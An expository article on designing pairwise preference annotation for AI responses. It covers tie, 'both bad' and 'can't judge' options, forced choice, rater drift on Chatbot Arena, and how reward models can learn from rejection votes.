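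The baseline has to come from a similar task. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues note in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that the share of false preferences can depend on the type of product, so a figure for potato chips is not a suitable baseline for AI responses. Annotators can see that two copies of the same text are identical, so such a pair would probably attract fewer false preferences than two identical drinks. Two differently worded responses of equal quality would be a closer equivalent to the drinks. Some taste researchers, including Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) in *Paired Preference Tests*, also use identical pairs to identify people who avoid answering "no preference".

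### Ties that save effort or embarrassment

Tasters underuse the tie option, but survey researchers worry more about overuse. People who satisfice give an answer that is good enough to move on, rather than doing the work a considered answer would take. "Don't know" is an easy answer for them, and "tie" might be too when the alternative is checking two long programs line by line.

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments from three household surveys that compared questions with and without a no-opinion option. The least educated respondents were the most likely to choose this option. Offering it reduced the number of usable answers but did not improve the remaining ones. If people had chosen it mainly to avoid guessing, the remaining answers should have been better. Many survey organisations stopped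 offering the option as a result.

In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans eight policy questions online. A random half could answer "don't know", and everyone could skip questions. Those with the "don't know" option used it or skipped 15% of the time, while those without it skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions, or 0.05%. An annotation form that only lets people skip a pair is therefore unlikely to collect the ties that a visible tie button would.

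On average, the "don't know" option moved the balance between support and opposition by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant. This fits Krosnick and colleagues' view that removing the option does little harm. But the effect was large among people who knew little about politics. When they had to take a side on whether to keep the federal estate tax, they split almost 50–50. When they could say "don't know", 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. The forced answers seem to have included many guesses, which pulled the result toward an even split. The option barely affected the best-informed people on this question. Less-informed people did not shift in the predicted direction on three of the eight questions, so not everyone who lacks an opinion guesses at random.

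This suggests that the effect of a tie option in annotation depends on how well raters know the subject. A programmer comparing two short functions can probably make a useful choice even when ties aren't allowed. A rater without legal training comparing two analyses of a contract may have only length and tone to judge by.

People also choose middle answers to avoid the embarrassment of admitting they have no opinion. *Middle alternatives revisited* describes face-to-face interviews in Britain in 2008 about the European Commission, nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Interviewers asked everyone who chose a "neither/nor" answer what they had meant by it. Between three quarters and nine tenths had no opinion, and only a minority held a middle view. The topics were chosen because they were obscure and many people would have no opinion on them, so the share would probably be lower for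 familiar topics.

People who hid their lack of an opinion tended to be more interested in the topic than those who openly said "don't know", so laziness does not explain the pattern well. They may have felt that they ought to have a view. In a second sample, offering half the respondents an explicit "don't know" option did not reduce the number of "neither/nor" answers. A paid rater may have even more reason to hide that a task is beyond them. A designer who adds a "can't judge" button should therefore not assume that the remaining ties all mean "equally good".

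Forced choice stops raters from marking a tie to avoid comparing two responses, but it doesn't make them compare carefully. A rater in a hurry can pick the response on the left every time, and each click will enter the dataset as a preference, whereas a careless tie would at least not add a false winner.

### Preferences invented on the spot

A rater who picks a winner may still have had no preference before being asked. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of the 200 cases.

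Some participants gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One had preferred an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer as their choice, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Asking raters to justify their votes is therefore a poor way to check that the votes reflect real preferences.

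The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were guesses. The page displayed only one response, so participants had to rely on memory, and some may have trusted the form over their own memory. In some cases their reasons still matched the response they had actually chosen. A more direct sign of weak preferences is that participants agreed with the published labels for these HH-RLHF pairs only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

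Wu also reversed 30% of the HH-RLHF labels and trained reward models on the altered data. Reversing the labels of the closest pairs changed which response the smaller model preferred in 40% of cases, compared with 23% for the clearest pairs. The experiment overstates the harm of honest guessing on close pairs, because random guesses would leave about half of the labels correct, whereas Wu reversed them all. It is closer to a case where raters share a bias that always favours the worse response.

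Ratings of single responses are also unstable. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person was thinking when they scored it.

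These numbers don't measure how common invented preferences are, because the team looked only at inconsistent scores and sorted them by its own judgement. PluriHarms gives a broader figure. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of people's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Inattention is an alternative explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the rest rated unambiguous prompts sensibly. This makes inattention less likely, though someone can pass an attention check and still lose focus later.

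A tie option helps more with non-attitudes than with constructed preferences, because raters who have no view about two greetings can say so. Someone who finds a reply balanced on Monday and evasive on Thursday may feel sure both times and never consider choosing a tie. The taste tests suggest that even many people with no preference would ignore the tie option.

### When to force a choice

Forced choice works better when many votes bear on the same question, small differences matter, and raters don't share a habit that decides their guesses. Suppose raters who feel that they are guessing are right 62% of the time, as Peirce was. The majority of 5 votes is then right 72% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right about 89% of the time. If all 25 raters had answered "tie", the information in their faint impressions would be lost.

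The votes can be on different pairs of responses. A developer who wants to know which of two similar models is better can collect one vote on each of 1,000 prompts and add them up.

A fairly weak habit is enough to spoil this. Suppose a share h of the guesses simply goes to the longer response, and the rest are right 62% of the time. When the shorter response is better, it gets

votes for the better response = (1 − h) × 0.62

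This falls below half once h exceeds 0.19, and above that, adding raters only makes the wrong result more certain. If the other guesses were right 70% of the time, as Jastrow's were, the threshold would be 0.29. Randomly swapping the left and right positions cancels out a habit of choosing one side, but nothing similar works for a habit of choosing the longer response, because it is longer on either side.

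A tie option is the better format when each pair gets one label and the labels will train a model, especially if raters are known to break ties by length or style. A standard training loss sets the same target for a guess as for a firm preference. Because training combines evidence across pairs, it can learn from faint impressions of quality, but it also learns raters' shared habits, such as favoring length or style. A tie option also helps more when raters know little about the subject. Even with the option, some raters will probably choose a tie to save effort when they have a real preference, and many guesses will remain from raters who never use it.

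If an extra click is acceptable, a designer can ask raters for a winner and then for a level of confidence, as Peirce and Jastrow did. An analyst can then count the votes marked 0 but give them less weight. Weighting each group of votes (those marked 0 and those marked higher) in proportion to its lead per vote raises the evidence in the three series to 15.7, 25.3 and 15.2. Each figure is higher than the one from forced choice or from dropping the zeros, though slightly inflated because the weights come from the same data. The method also records how often raters felt they were guessing, which forced choice alone does not.

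## Choosing the answer options and writing the tie instructions

A designer who decides to record ties must also choose the buttons and define them. Some forms have one tie button, some separate "both good" from "both bad", and some replace the tie with an option for a very weak preference. The meaning of "tie" can also differ between forms.

### Early answer sets

OpenAI used rankings for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that labelers rated each response to a prompt from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the responses. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. If a labeler puts one of five responses first, ties the next three and puts one last, the ranking yields 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, 3 of which are ties.

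A ranking yields a lot of data from one reading, but it can't record every opinion. As with the cups of coffee, a labeler may see no difference between B and C, or between C and D, and still prefer B to D. To complete the ranking, this labeler must either call B and D equal or rank one of two responses that seem the same above the other.

Meta used forced choice to collect over a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023). Raters chose a winner and then marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last option is close to a tie, but raters still had to choose a winner. Anthropic went further with HH-RLHF and left out the weakest preferences as well as ties, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers collect and use such data. It quotes the company's researchers as including only preferences "stronger than the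 weakest available".

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) followed Anthropic and Meta in not offering "equally good" as an answer. They wanted to stop raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences. Their form had the six-step scale that *HelpSteer3-Preference* later used, plus the answer "Neither response is valid". Raters who considered two responses tied in every other respect had to prefer the shorter one. Some raters still wrote in their comments that the responses were equal.

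When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings do. But raters who follow the length rule also agree with each other, because they all pick the shorter response. Some of the 45.5% may therefore be pairs in which no rater saw a difference in quality.

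Annotators for Aya, an open multilingual model, had more ways to decline to pick a winner. According to *Aya Model* (2024), they could answer "Both good", "Both bad" or "Incomprehensible prompt", but had to use ties "sparingly". This wording probably lowers the tie rate, though each rater must decide how sparing to be.

### Forms from 2025 and 2026

Chatbot Arena has had the same four answer options for years. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists them as "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". The site's developers explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the last two are for people "who are unsure", and that anyone who can't choose may keep chatting until they can pick a winner. LMArena, which runs the site, tells visitors that they may find a tie or find both responses below their standards. It adds, "You decide," and gives no detailed criteria.

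The site's newer interface gives people another reason to pick a winner. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that visitors can ask a follow-up question after voting, and that the next two models receive the winning response as part of the conversation. Someone who wants to continue from a particular response may vote for it even if the two responses were about equal.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the seven answers and the length rule but defined "Neither response is valid" more narrowly. Raters can choose it only if both responses score 1 or 2 on a 5-point helpfulness scale and the faults are egregious. If both responses do what the prompt asked without a critical error, raters have to choose a winner, even if both could be better. Before comparing responses, raters flag unsuitable tasks, such as tasks outside the coding set that require programming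 skills.

Several other recent forms have a tie button:

- *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes five answers with "Tie" in the middle.
- NVIDIA runs an arena in which annotators compare models' answers to questions about driving videos.
- *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) tests Arabic–English models trained to follow an Islamic ethical framework.
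- Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, asked people to compare written plans for images.
- *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* used human comparisons to check an automatic scoring program.

The table shows what a rater with no preference does on each form.

| Form | Both are equally good | Both are bad | The rater can't judge |
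|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | "Tie" | "Both are bad" | "Tie" or "both are bad" |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Slightly prefer the shorter one | "Neither response is valid" | Flag unsuitable tasks first |
| *Command A* | "Tie" | "Tie", if equally bad | No separate answer |
| NVIDIA arena | "Tie" | Mark both as bad | Skip |
| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | "Tie" | "Both Fail" | Choose an answer and add a comment |
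| Luo and colleagues | "Tie" | "Tie", if equally bad | Flag faulty items, and still answer if possible |
| *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* | "Tie" | "Both bad / cannot judge" | "Both bad / cannot judge" |

Chatbot Arena lets people choose "tie" when they are unsure. Luo and colleagues told annotators not to choose it out of uncertainty when one response had a clear advantage, but only when there was no "stable, explainable winner". That covers two strong responses, two weak ones, and two whose advantages cancel out. The majority answer was a tie on 115 of 720 comparisons, or 16%. A similar tie rate on Chatbot Arena would not mean the same thing, because some of the ties could come from people who were unsure.

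### One opinion in three answer sets

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. Response A is "Canberra" and response B is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Three raters all think both answers are right and neither is better.

Suppose three raters find responses A and B equally good, and A is shorter. On Chatbot Arena, they record three ties. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference rules, all three must record a slight preference for A because it is shorter. Their average is a full step in A's favour, so the pair enters training with A as the winner. On the Llama 2 form, each rater has to guess, so the result might be two votes for B and one for A, all marked "negligibly better/ unsure".

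The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines include an example in which both responses are wrong. A user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response says 8 pm and the other says 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on the season.

| Form | Canberra pair | Singapore pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Three ties | Three "both are bad" votes |
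| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three votes for the shorter response | Three "neither" votes, and the pair leaves the dataset |
| Llama 2 | Three guesses marked "negligibly better/ unsure" | Three guesses marked "negligibly better/ unsure" |

Only Chatbot Arena records both opinions accurately. In the Llama 2 data, two good answers look the same as two useless ones, although a developer who keeps the strength marks can still find and remove these pairs. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the three votes for "Canberra." look like a real, unanimous preference.

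The length rule can have a large effect on a dataset. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, 300 are near-ties. If length is unrelated to quality in the other 700, and raters recognise every near-tie and follow the rule, the shorter response wins 350 + 300 = 650 times. A reward model that used only length would then give the shorter response an advantage of log(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62.

A developer may want ties to go to the shorter response, to counter raters' frequent preference for longer ones. But raters don't need to apply this rule themselves. If they answer "tie", a program can pick the shorter response afterwards, and the developer can later change or drop the rule. Once raters have applied it, nobody can separate those votes from real preferences for a concise answer.

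### What each option gains and loses

A single tie button is the quickest option to explain, and it is enough if the only question is which of two models is better. However, it gives two excellent responses the same label as two terrible ones. Cohere's form has annotators score each response from 1 to 5 before comparing them, which distinguishes a tie between two 5s from a tie between two 1s but adds two ratings per pair.

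Separate "both good" and "both bad" buttons record the difference in one click, and let a developer find prompts that no model handles well. The drawback is that "both bad" depends on each rater's standard of acceptability. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* gave its assessors written definitions of "Tie" and "Both Fail". The assessors were the three senior team leads responsible for putting the ethical framework into practice, so they should have understood it well. Each judged the same two models on the same 150 prompts:

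| Assessor | Original model better | Newly trained model better | Tie | Both Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 lead | 7.3% | 35.3% | 25.3% | 32.0% |
| Team 2 lead | 14.0% | 58.0% | 22.0% | 6.0% |
| Team 3 lead | 22.0% | 60.7% | 12.0% | 5.3% |

All three preferred the newly trained model, so the main result didn't depend on who was judging, but the "Both Fail" rate varied by judge. People's standards may also rise over time, as the title of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* suggests.

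This matters most when one vote can remove a pair, as in HelpSteer3-Preference. That rule would remove at least 48 of the 150 prompts if applied to the "Both Fail" votes above, because the Team 1 lead alone rejected that many. Requiring two votes would remove at most 17, because the other two leads cast only 17 such votes between them. A designer who lets raters reject pairs should decide in advance how many votes are needed to remove one.

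Analysts must also decide how to score a "both bad" vote. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a recoded set of Chatbot Arena votes, gives a win 1 point, a tie half a point, and a loss or "both bad" nothing. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* counts "both bad / cannot judge" as half a win for each side, the same as a tie. A model with 40 wins, 30 losses, 10 ties and 20 "both bad" votes scores 45% under the first rule and 55% under the second. Annotators in the second study chose a tie in 36.5% of answers and "both bad / cannot judge" in 8.3%, but its scoring discarded that distinction.

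A "can't judge" button gives annotators an alternative to marking a tie when they can't assess a pair. It also makes it easy to avoid hard pairs, which may be the ones a developer most needs. Luo and colleagues therefore let annotators flag an item for faults such as missing text or an ambiguous brief, but not because the choice was difficult or the responses were close. Annotators still had to answer when they could. This works when the annotators are competent to judge every item. If some prompts need specialist knowledge, a skip button like NVIDIA's is safer, because a forced answer from someone who can't follow the response is of little use.

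The weakest-preference step records faint impressions that a tie would lose, like those Peirce and Jastrow found in their own guesses. A developer can still treat these votes as ties later. But a rater who sees no difference has to pick a winner anyway. Another problem is that Meta's label combines "negligibly better", which describes the responses, with "unsure", which describes the rater.

A form can offer both a weak preference and a tie, as MultiPref's five-point scale does. Raters still often chose the tie, which made up 26.3% of the MultiPref annotations that remained after *ResponseRank* (2025) removed long texts. Cohere found that using all five points instead of wins, ties and losses didn't change how its models ranked, but that the extra options helped annotators feel confident in their answers. These options may therefore be worth offering even if the analyst later merges them.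 They don't guarantee reliable answers, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the "slightly better" votes were inconsistent.

For most new datasets, a reasonable default is five answer options: A is better, B is better, both acceptable, both bad, and can't judge. A designer who wants to record slight preferences can add a "slightly better" option for each response.

### Writing the instructions

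Before adding a tie button, a designer should check that the planned analysis can use tie answers. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated 10,000 experiments in which observers answered "no preference" whenever the difference fell below a threshold. Counting each such answer as half a vote for each side made the estimates more precise but biased them. Removing the bias requires a model of how people use the option. The guide's software had no such model, so the guide advised users not to offer the option.

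The next step is to define the smallest difference that counts. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* told assessors that minor differences in style should generally not decide the outcome and should be marked "Tie". In HelpSteer3-Preference, by contrast, a difference that is minor or a matter of personal taste makes a response "slightly better". Two correct answers that differ only in their use of bullet points therefore count as a tie in the first project and a preference in the second.

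Whether raters should count personal taste depends on what the project measures. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive, so personal taste was part of what the study was meant to measure. A project that tests medical accuracy should exclude taste. The instructions need to state whose preference the rater is reporting and give examples of differences too small to matter. Otherwise, each rater will apply their own threshold for a tie.

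Raters also need to know which criterion decides when each response is better in a different way. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* put correctness first and let length, fluency, politeness and formatting count only between otherwise tied responses. The instructions should also state the last criterion that can break a tie. HelpSteer3-Preference is unclear about this. One part of its guidelines says that raters "should" prefer the shorter of two tied responses, while another says only that a preference based on length is "acceptable", so two careful raters could treat the same pair differently.

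The definitions of a tie and "both bad" should leave no gap between them. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* defines "Tie" as both responses being of high quality and "Both Fail" as neither being adequate, so two mediocre but usable responses fit neither option. Renaming "Tie" to "both acceptable" closes this gap.

For a general chat dataset, the definitions might read:

- "A is better" or "B is better": You can name a difference that would matter to the person who wrote the prompt. Consider correctness first, then whether the response does what the person asked, then clarity.
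- "Both acceptable": Both responses are usable, and you can't name such a difference. Ignore small differences in wording, layout and length.
- "Both bad": Each response has a fault that makes it unusable. Choose this even if one is slightly less bad.
- "Can't judge": You would need knowledge that you don't have. Don't choose this just because the responses are close.

Asking raters for reasons helps check how they understand these definitions. *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025), which collected comparisons of slide presentations, required raters to explain every answer in one to three sentences, including "A and B are of Similar Quality". Professionals also picked up to three reasons from a list, such as "Clearer transitions in A". Such a list needs entries that fit a tie, such as "same content in different words" or "each is better in a different way".

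Every answer should take the same effort to explain. If only ties or only preferences need an explanation, raters can save time by choosing the other. The form should also let raters give their actual reason. HelpSteer3-Preference required explanations to begin by saying that one response was better, unless neither was valid, so a rater who thought the responses were equal had no truthful way to begin.

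*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* used short questions instead of a written explanation. Before choosing A, B or "Tie", annotators said whether the final answers were equivalent, whether one response had more complete support or more specific reasoning, and whether any citations added substance. If a rater says that A has better support and then answers "Tie", the designer can see which difference the rater thought was too small to matter. Answering these questions is slow, so the method suits a pilot or a small sample better than a whole dataset.

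Examples should be close to the boundaries between answer options, because raters rarely need help with obvious cases. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines include two correct explanations of photosynthesis, one labeled "slightly better" for its better formatting and additional facts. A designer can use such a pair to show where a win begins, then remove the extra facts to show a tie. Luo and colleagues used three kinds of difficult case: useful but clichéd ideas, vivid ideas that missed the task, and unusual ideas with too little detail. For the definitions above, a designer would also need a pair of flawed but usable responses and a pair of unusable responses, one slightly less bad than the other.

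A pilot shows whether people apply the definitions the same way. All raters should judge the same pairs, perhaps 100, so that differences in their tie rates can't come from the material. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, found that annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those with higher tie rates agreed less with the group, and the paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. But a person who answers "tie" more often also leaves fewer decisive votes for building a ranking, so the ranking may be less accurate even if every tie is honest.

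A high or low tie rate is therefore a reason to talk to a rater rather than exclude them. The most useful pairs to discuss are those that some raters called a tie and others called a win or "both bad". If the raters noticed the same difference but disagreed about whether it mattered, the definition needs work. If some missed a factual error, they may need more time or training. After revising the wording, the designer should test it on new pairs, since raters will remember discussing the old ones. The wording should stay fixed during collection, because changing it can shift the tie rate even if the responses differ in quality as much as before.

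## What a "both bad" answer measures

A "both bad" answer is an absolute judgment, whereas the other options on the form compare the two responses. It depends on the rater's standard for what is good enough, which can change even when the responses stay the same.

### The acceptance threshold

The acceptance threshold, r, is the lowest quality that a rater will accept. If a rater perceives the quality of two responses as q_A and q_B, the rule is

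"both bad" if max(q_A, q_B) < r

If the better response reaches the threshold, the rater goes on to compare the two. Suppose raters score perceived quality from 0 to 10, and the threshold rises from 5 to 7:

| Perceived quality of A and B | Answer when r = 5 | Answer when r = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | A is better | Both bad |
| 6 and 6 | Tie | Both bad |
| 8 and 4 | A is better | A is better |
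| 4 and 2 | Both bad | Both bad |

In the first row, A is still 2 points better than B, but the higher threshold turns a win for A into a rejection of both. The last row shows that "both bad" doesn't mean "equally bad". The HelpSteer3-Preference instructions from Wang and colleagues blur this distinction, because raters who rejected both responses had to begin their explanation by calling one "as unhelpful as" the other.

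A rater can also become harsher without raising the threshold. Someone who starts checking facts may find an invented statistic in A and judge its quality to be 4.5 instead of 6, which is below even the old threshold. The vote would be the same as if the threshold had risen.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked for changes in voters' standards on Chatbot Arena. They used the site's public record of votes from May 2023, just after it added the "both are bad" button, to August 2024. Voters didn't know which models they were judging. The researchers kept only models whose versions don't change, such as dated releases from OpenAI and Anthropic and models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

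They compared each pair only with itself at other times, so a change in which models the site offered could not produce a trend. The table gives the average change per month in percentage points:

| Outcome | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| Decisive votes | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Ties | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

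On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both bad", so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. The rise is also visible without a statistical model. The "both bad" share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Neither change in the tie rate was statistically significant. This is slightly surprising, because a higher threshold should also turn some ties between mediocre responses into "both bad". Perhaps few ties were close to the threshold, or other voters switched from decisive votes to ties and replaced the lost ties, but the totals can't show which votes changed.

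The stronger model's share of decisive votes helps rule out carelessness. If voters had stopped paying attention, that share should have moved toward 50%, but in 2024 it stayed at about 66.5%. The evidence is weaker for 2023, when the site had far fewer votes and the share fell by as much as 9.4 points before partly recovering.

Across the whole site, the "both bad" share changed little, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. By then, an average model would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023, so a developer who tracked only the raw "both bad" rate would have missed this improvement.

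### Did the voters change, or something else?

The rise could have come from harder prompts, from changes to the site or from a different crowd of voters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested these explanations by repeating the analysis on narrower comparisons:

| Comparison | Change in "both bad" per month |
|---|---|
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject, difficulty and length | +1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | +1.30 |
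| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | +1.41 |
| Only models whose responses kept a stable length | +1.16 |
| Only within periods between changes to the voting page | +1.03 |
| The same voter over at least a month | +1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | +2.30 |
| First votes of new voters, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

The check on response length tests whether a company ran an unchanged model with new settings, which would often change how much the model writes. The last three rows suggest that the voters themselves changed. Individual voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been, so replacing experienced raters with new ones would not restore the old standard.

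One strong response doesn't seem enough to raise a voter's standard. The strength of the models in a voter's previous comparison had almost no effect on the next vote, and the slight effect for individual voters went in the opposite direction. This is consistent with standards rising gradually as people get used to better AI, on the site or elsewhere.

Gaps in the record leave some room for other explanations. It contains no prompts or responses, so the analysis had to rely on labels such as "complex" or "maths" and could not follow one fixed prompt over time. The voter identifiers come from network addresses, which several people can share. Most pairs were on the site only briefly, and half of the votes were on pairs with 2.1 months of history or less. The record also does not show what other AI systems voters had used, or whether they had raised their thresholds or were looking harder for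 faults. The voters chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, so paid raters with written definitions may drift less, which a project can measure for itself.

### Correcting for a moving standard

The drift was similar across models, so votes on some models can be used to correct the results of others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried this on 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. Without a correction, 17 of them appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that drift from the model's own results. The average trend fell to 0.19 points a month.

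A developer can do the same with reference pairs, a fixed set of prompts and saved responses that raters judge in every round. Suppose the "both bad" rate for a product rises from 15% in January to 22% in June, while the rate on the reference pairs rises from 18% to 24%. The change left after the correction is

(22 − 15) − (24 − 18) = 1 percentage point

so most of the apparent decline comes from harsher raters.

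Measuring the drift takes many votes. With 1,000 independent votes on reference pairs in each round and a "both bad" rate of about 17%, the 95% margin of error on the change between rounds is 3.3 points. A 1-point margin would take nearly 11,000 votes per round. Using the same pairs each time removes some of this noise, but with a small reference set, only a large drift is detectable.

Saved responses are a stricter reference than an unchanged model, which still has to answer new prompts. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) used an unchanged model to link two rounds of voting on language models that AI agents had trained. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was rated 207 points below the unchanged model in the first round and 35 points below it in the second, after more training. This comparison accounts for a change in the voters, but people asked different questions in the second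 round, and some of them may have suited the newer model better.

Reference pairs should look like any other pair, so that raters don't treat them as a test. Raters who remember a pair may also repeat their old answer, which would hide a change in their standard. A large pool helps, because each rater then needs to see only a few of the pairs in each round.

Every label also needs a date. If a developer combines acceptability labels from 2023 and 2026 without dates, nobody can later separate the two standards. If users now expect more, the uncorrected rate is the better measure of how satisfied they are. Correcting for the higher standard gives a better measure of whether the product changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend reporting both rates. They also suggest asking two questions about each pair, which response is better and whether the responses are acceptable, so that the developer still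 gets a comparison when an annotator rejects both.

### What merging or dropping the answer loses

Suppose a developer tests five models on two prompts and has raters compare all ten pairs of responses to each. The first prompt asks for a birthday greeting, and raters mark every pair as a tie between good responses. The second asks for a legal deadline, all five models give the wrong date, and raters mark every pair "both bad". If the form has only one option for both kinds of tie, each prompt gets ten ties, and the developer can't tell that every model did well on the first prompt and failed the second.

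Recording "both bad" votes as ties can hide a large share of failures. Voters in the first round of *RSI Arena* cast 159 ties and 129 "both bad" votes. If the vote records had merged them, 45% of the 288 recorded ties would have been rejections. The records kept them separate, although the ratings counted each as half a win for both models.

Dropping the answers causes a different problem, because it removes hard prompts more often than easy ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prompts are hard, and raters reject both responses on 40% of the hard prompts and 5% of the easy ones. After the developer drops the rejected pairs, 120 hard prompts and 760 easy ones remain. Hard prompts have fallen from 20% of the dataset to under 14%, and the remaining ones are those the models could already handle.

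Discarding "both bad" pairs is nevertheless common. HelpSteer3-Preference leaves them out. Similarly, in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, a simulated teacher skips a comparison when the better of the two attempts falls below a set threshold. Otherwise, if the two are about equally good, the teacher gives each a label of 0.5.

One "both bad" vote covers only two responses, so to find prompts on which every model fails, a developer has to keep the prompt text and collect votes on several models. The prompt itself may also be at fault. An answer like "Incomprehensible prompt" in *Aya Model* keeps such prompts from counting as model failures.

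### Training on "both bad" answers

An ordinary reward model can't learn from a "both bad" answer, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. To use these answers, a model needs a fixed score that marks the threshold for an acceptable response.

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, added one and trained on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Their system reads a prompt and predicts a score for each of 130 language models on that prompt. It treats every comparison as if a third, imaginary "bad" model with a score of 0 were also competing. If models A and B have scores a and b,

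P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

P(A wins) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + λ × exp(b) + 1)

The formula for B is the same with a and b exchanged, and a tie has the remaining probability. The system also predicts λ for each prompt. It is at least 1, and higher values make ties more likely. With λ = 1.5, two equally strong models produce these results:

| Score of both models | One model wins | Tie | Both bad |
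|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 4% | 58% |
| 0 | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| 2 | 76% | 18% | 6% |

The scores here also measure absolute quality, whereas the Bradley–Terry model would treat all three rows alike. Frick and colleagues convert a score s into a rough measure of reliability, exp(s) / (1 + exp(s)), which estimates how often a model's response meets the voter's minimum standard. By this measure, OpenAI's o1 and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini were about equally reliable at writing suspenseful horror stories, but their reliability differed at arithmetic.

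The team used the scores to send each prompt to the model predicted to do best. In January 2025 the best version of this router ranked first on Chatbot Arena with a rating of 1389, compared with 1364 for the strongest single model it could route to. All the versions in that test were trained on "both bad" votes, so the result doesn't show how much those votes helped.

A change in voters' standards over time would distort these scores. In the fourteen long-running pairs, the "both bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. For two equally strong models, that rise would cause the formula to lower each model's score from 1.0 to 0.5 and its reliability from 73% to 62%, even though neither model had changed. A developer who trains on votes from a long period should therefore let the fixed point vary by date, or use reference pairs to adjust it.

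Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, applied almost the same formula to individual responses, without a tie option. Their reward model learns from raters who either choose a response or reject them all, and a score above 0 means that a response is acceptable. When a rater rejects both responses in a pair, the training loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(a) + exp(b))

When the two responses have scores of 1 and 0, the loss for a "both bad" answer is 1.55. Lowering both scores by 1 reduces the loss to 0.86, so training on this answer pushes both scores down.

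A score with a meaningful zero is useful when a system generates many responses and returns the highest-scoring one, since the best of 32 may still be poor. Rho and Lee tested this on movie reviews, with a sentiment model plus random noise in place of human raters. As the number of responses per prompt rose from 1 to 32, the bad responses that the reward model accepted rose from 104 to 210. A stricter version stopped after 16 responses if the best one was clearly above zero, and otherwise generated 16 more and required a still higher score. It accepted only 63 bad responses, but wrongly rejected 548 good ones, up from 74.

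Both versions used a reward model trained on rejections, so the drop from 210 to 63 comes from the higher threshold. But without rejections in the training data, there would have been no zero from which to set that threshold.

Developers who train this way should not delete some of the rejections to balance the dataset. The score is the log odds that a rater picks the response over rejecting everything, so deleting half of the rejections at random doubles those odds and adds log 2, or about 0.69, to every score. A response with a true score of −0.5 would then score about 0.19 and appear acceptable.

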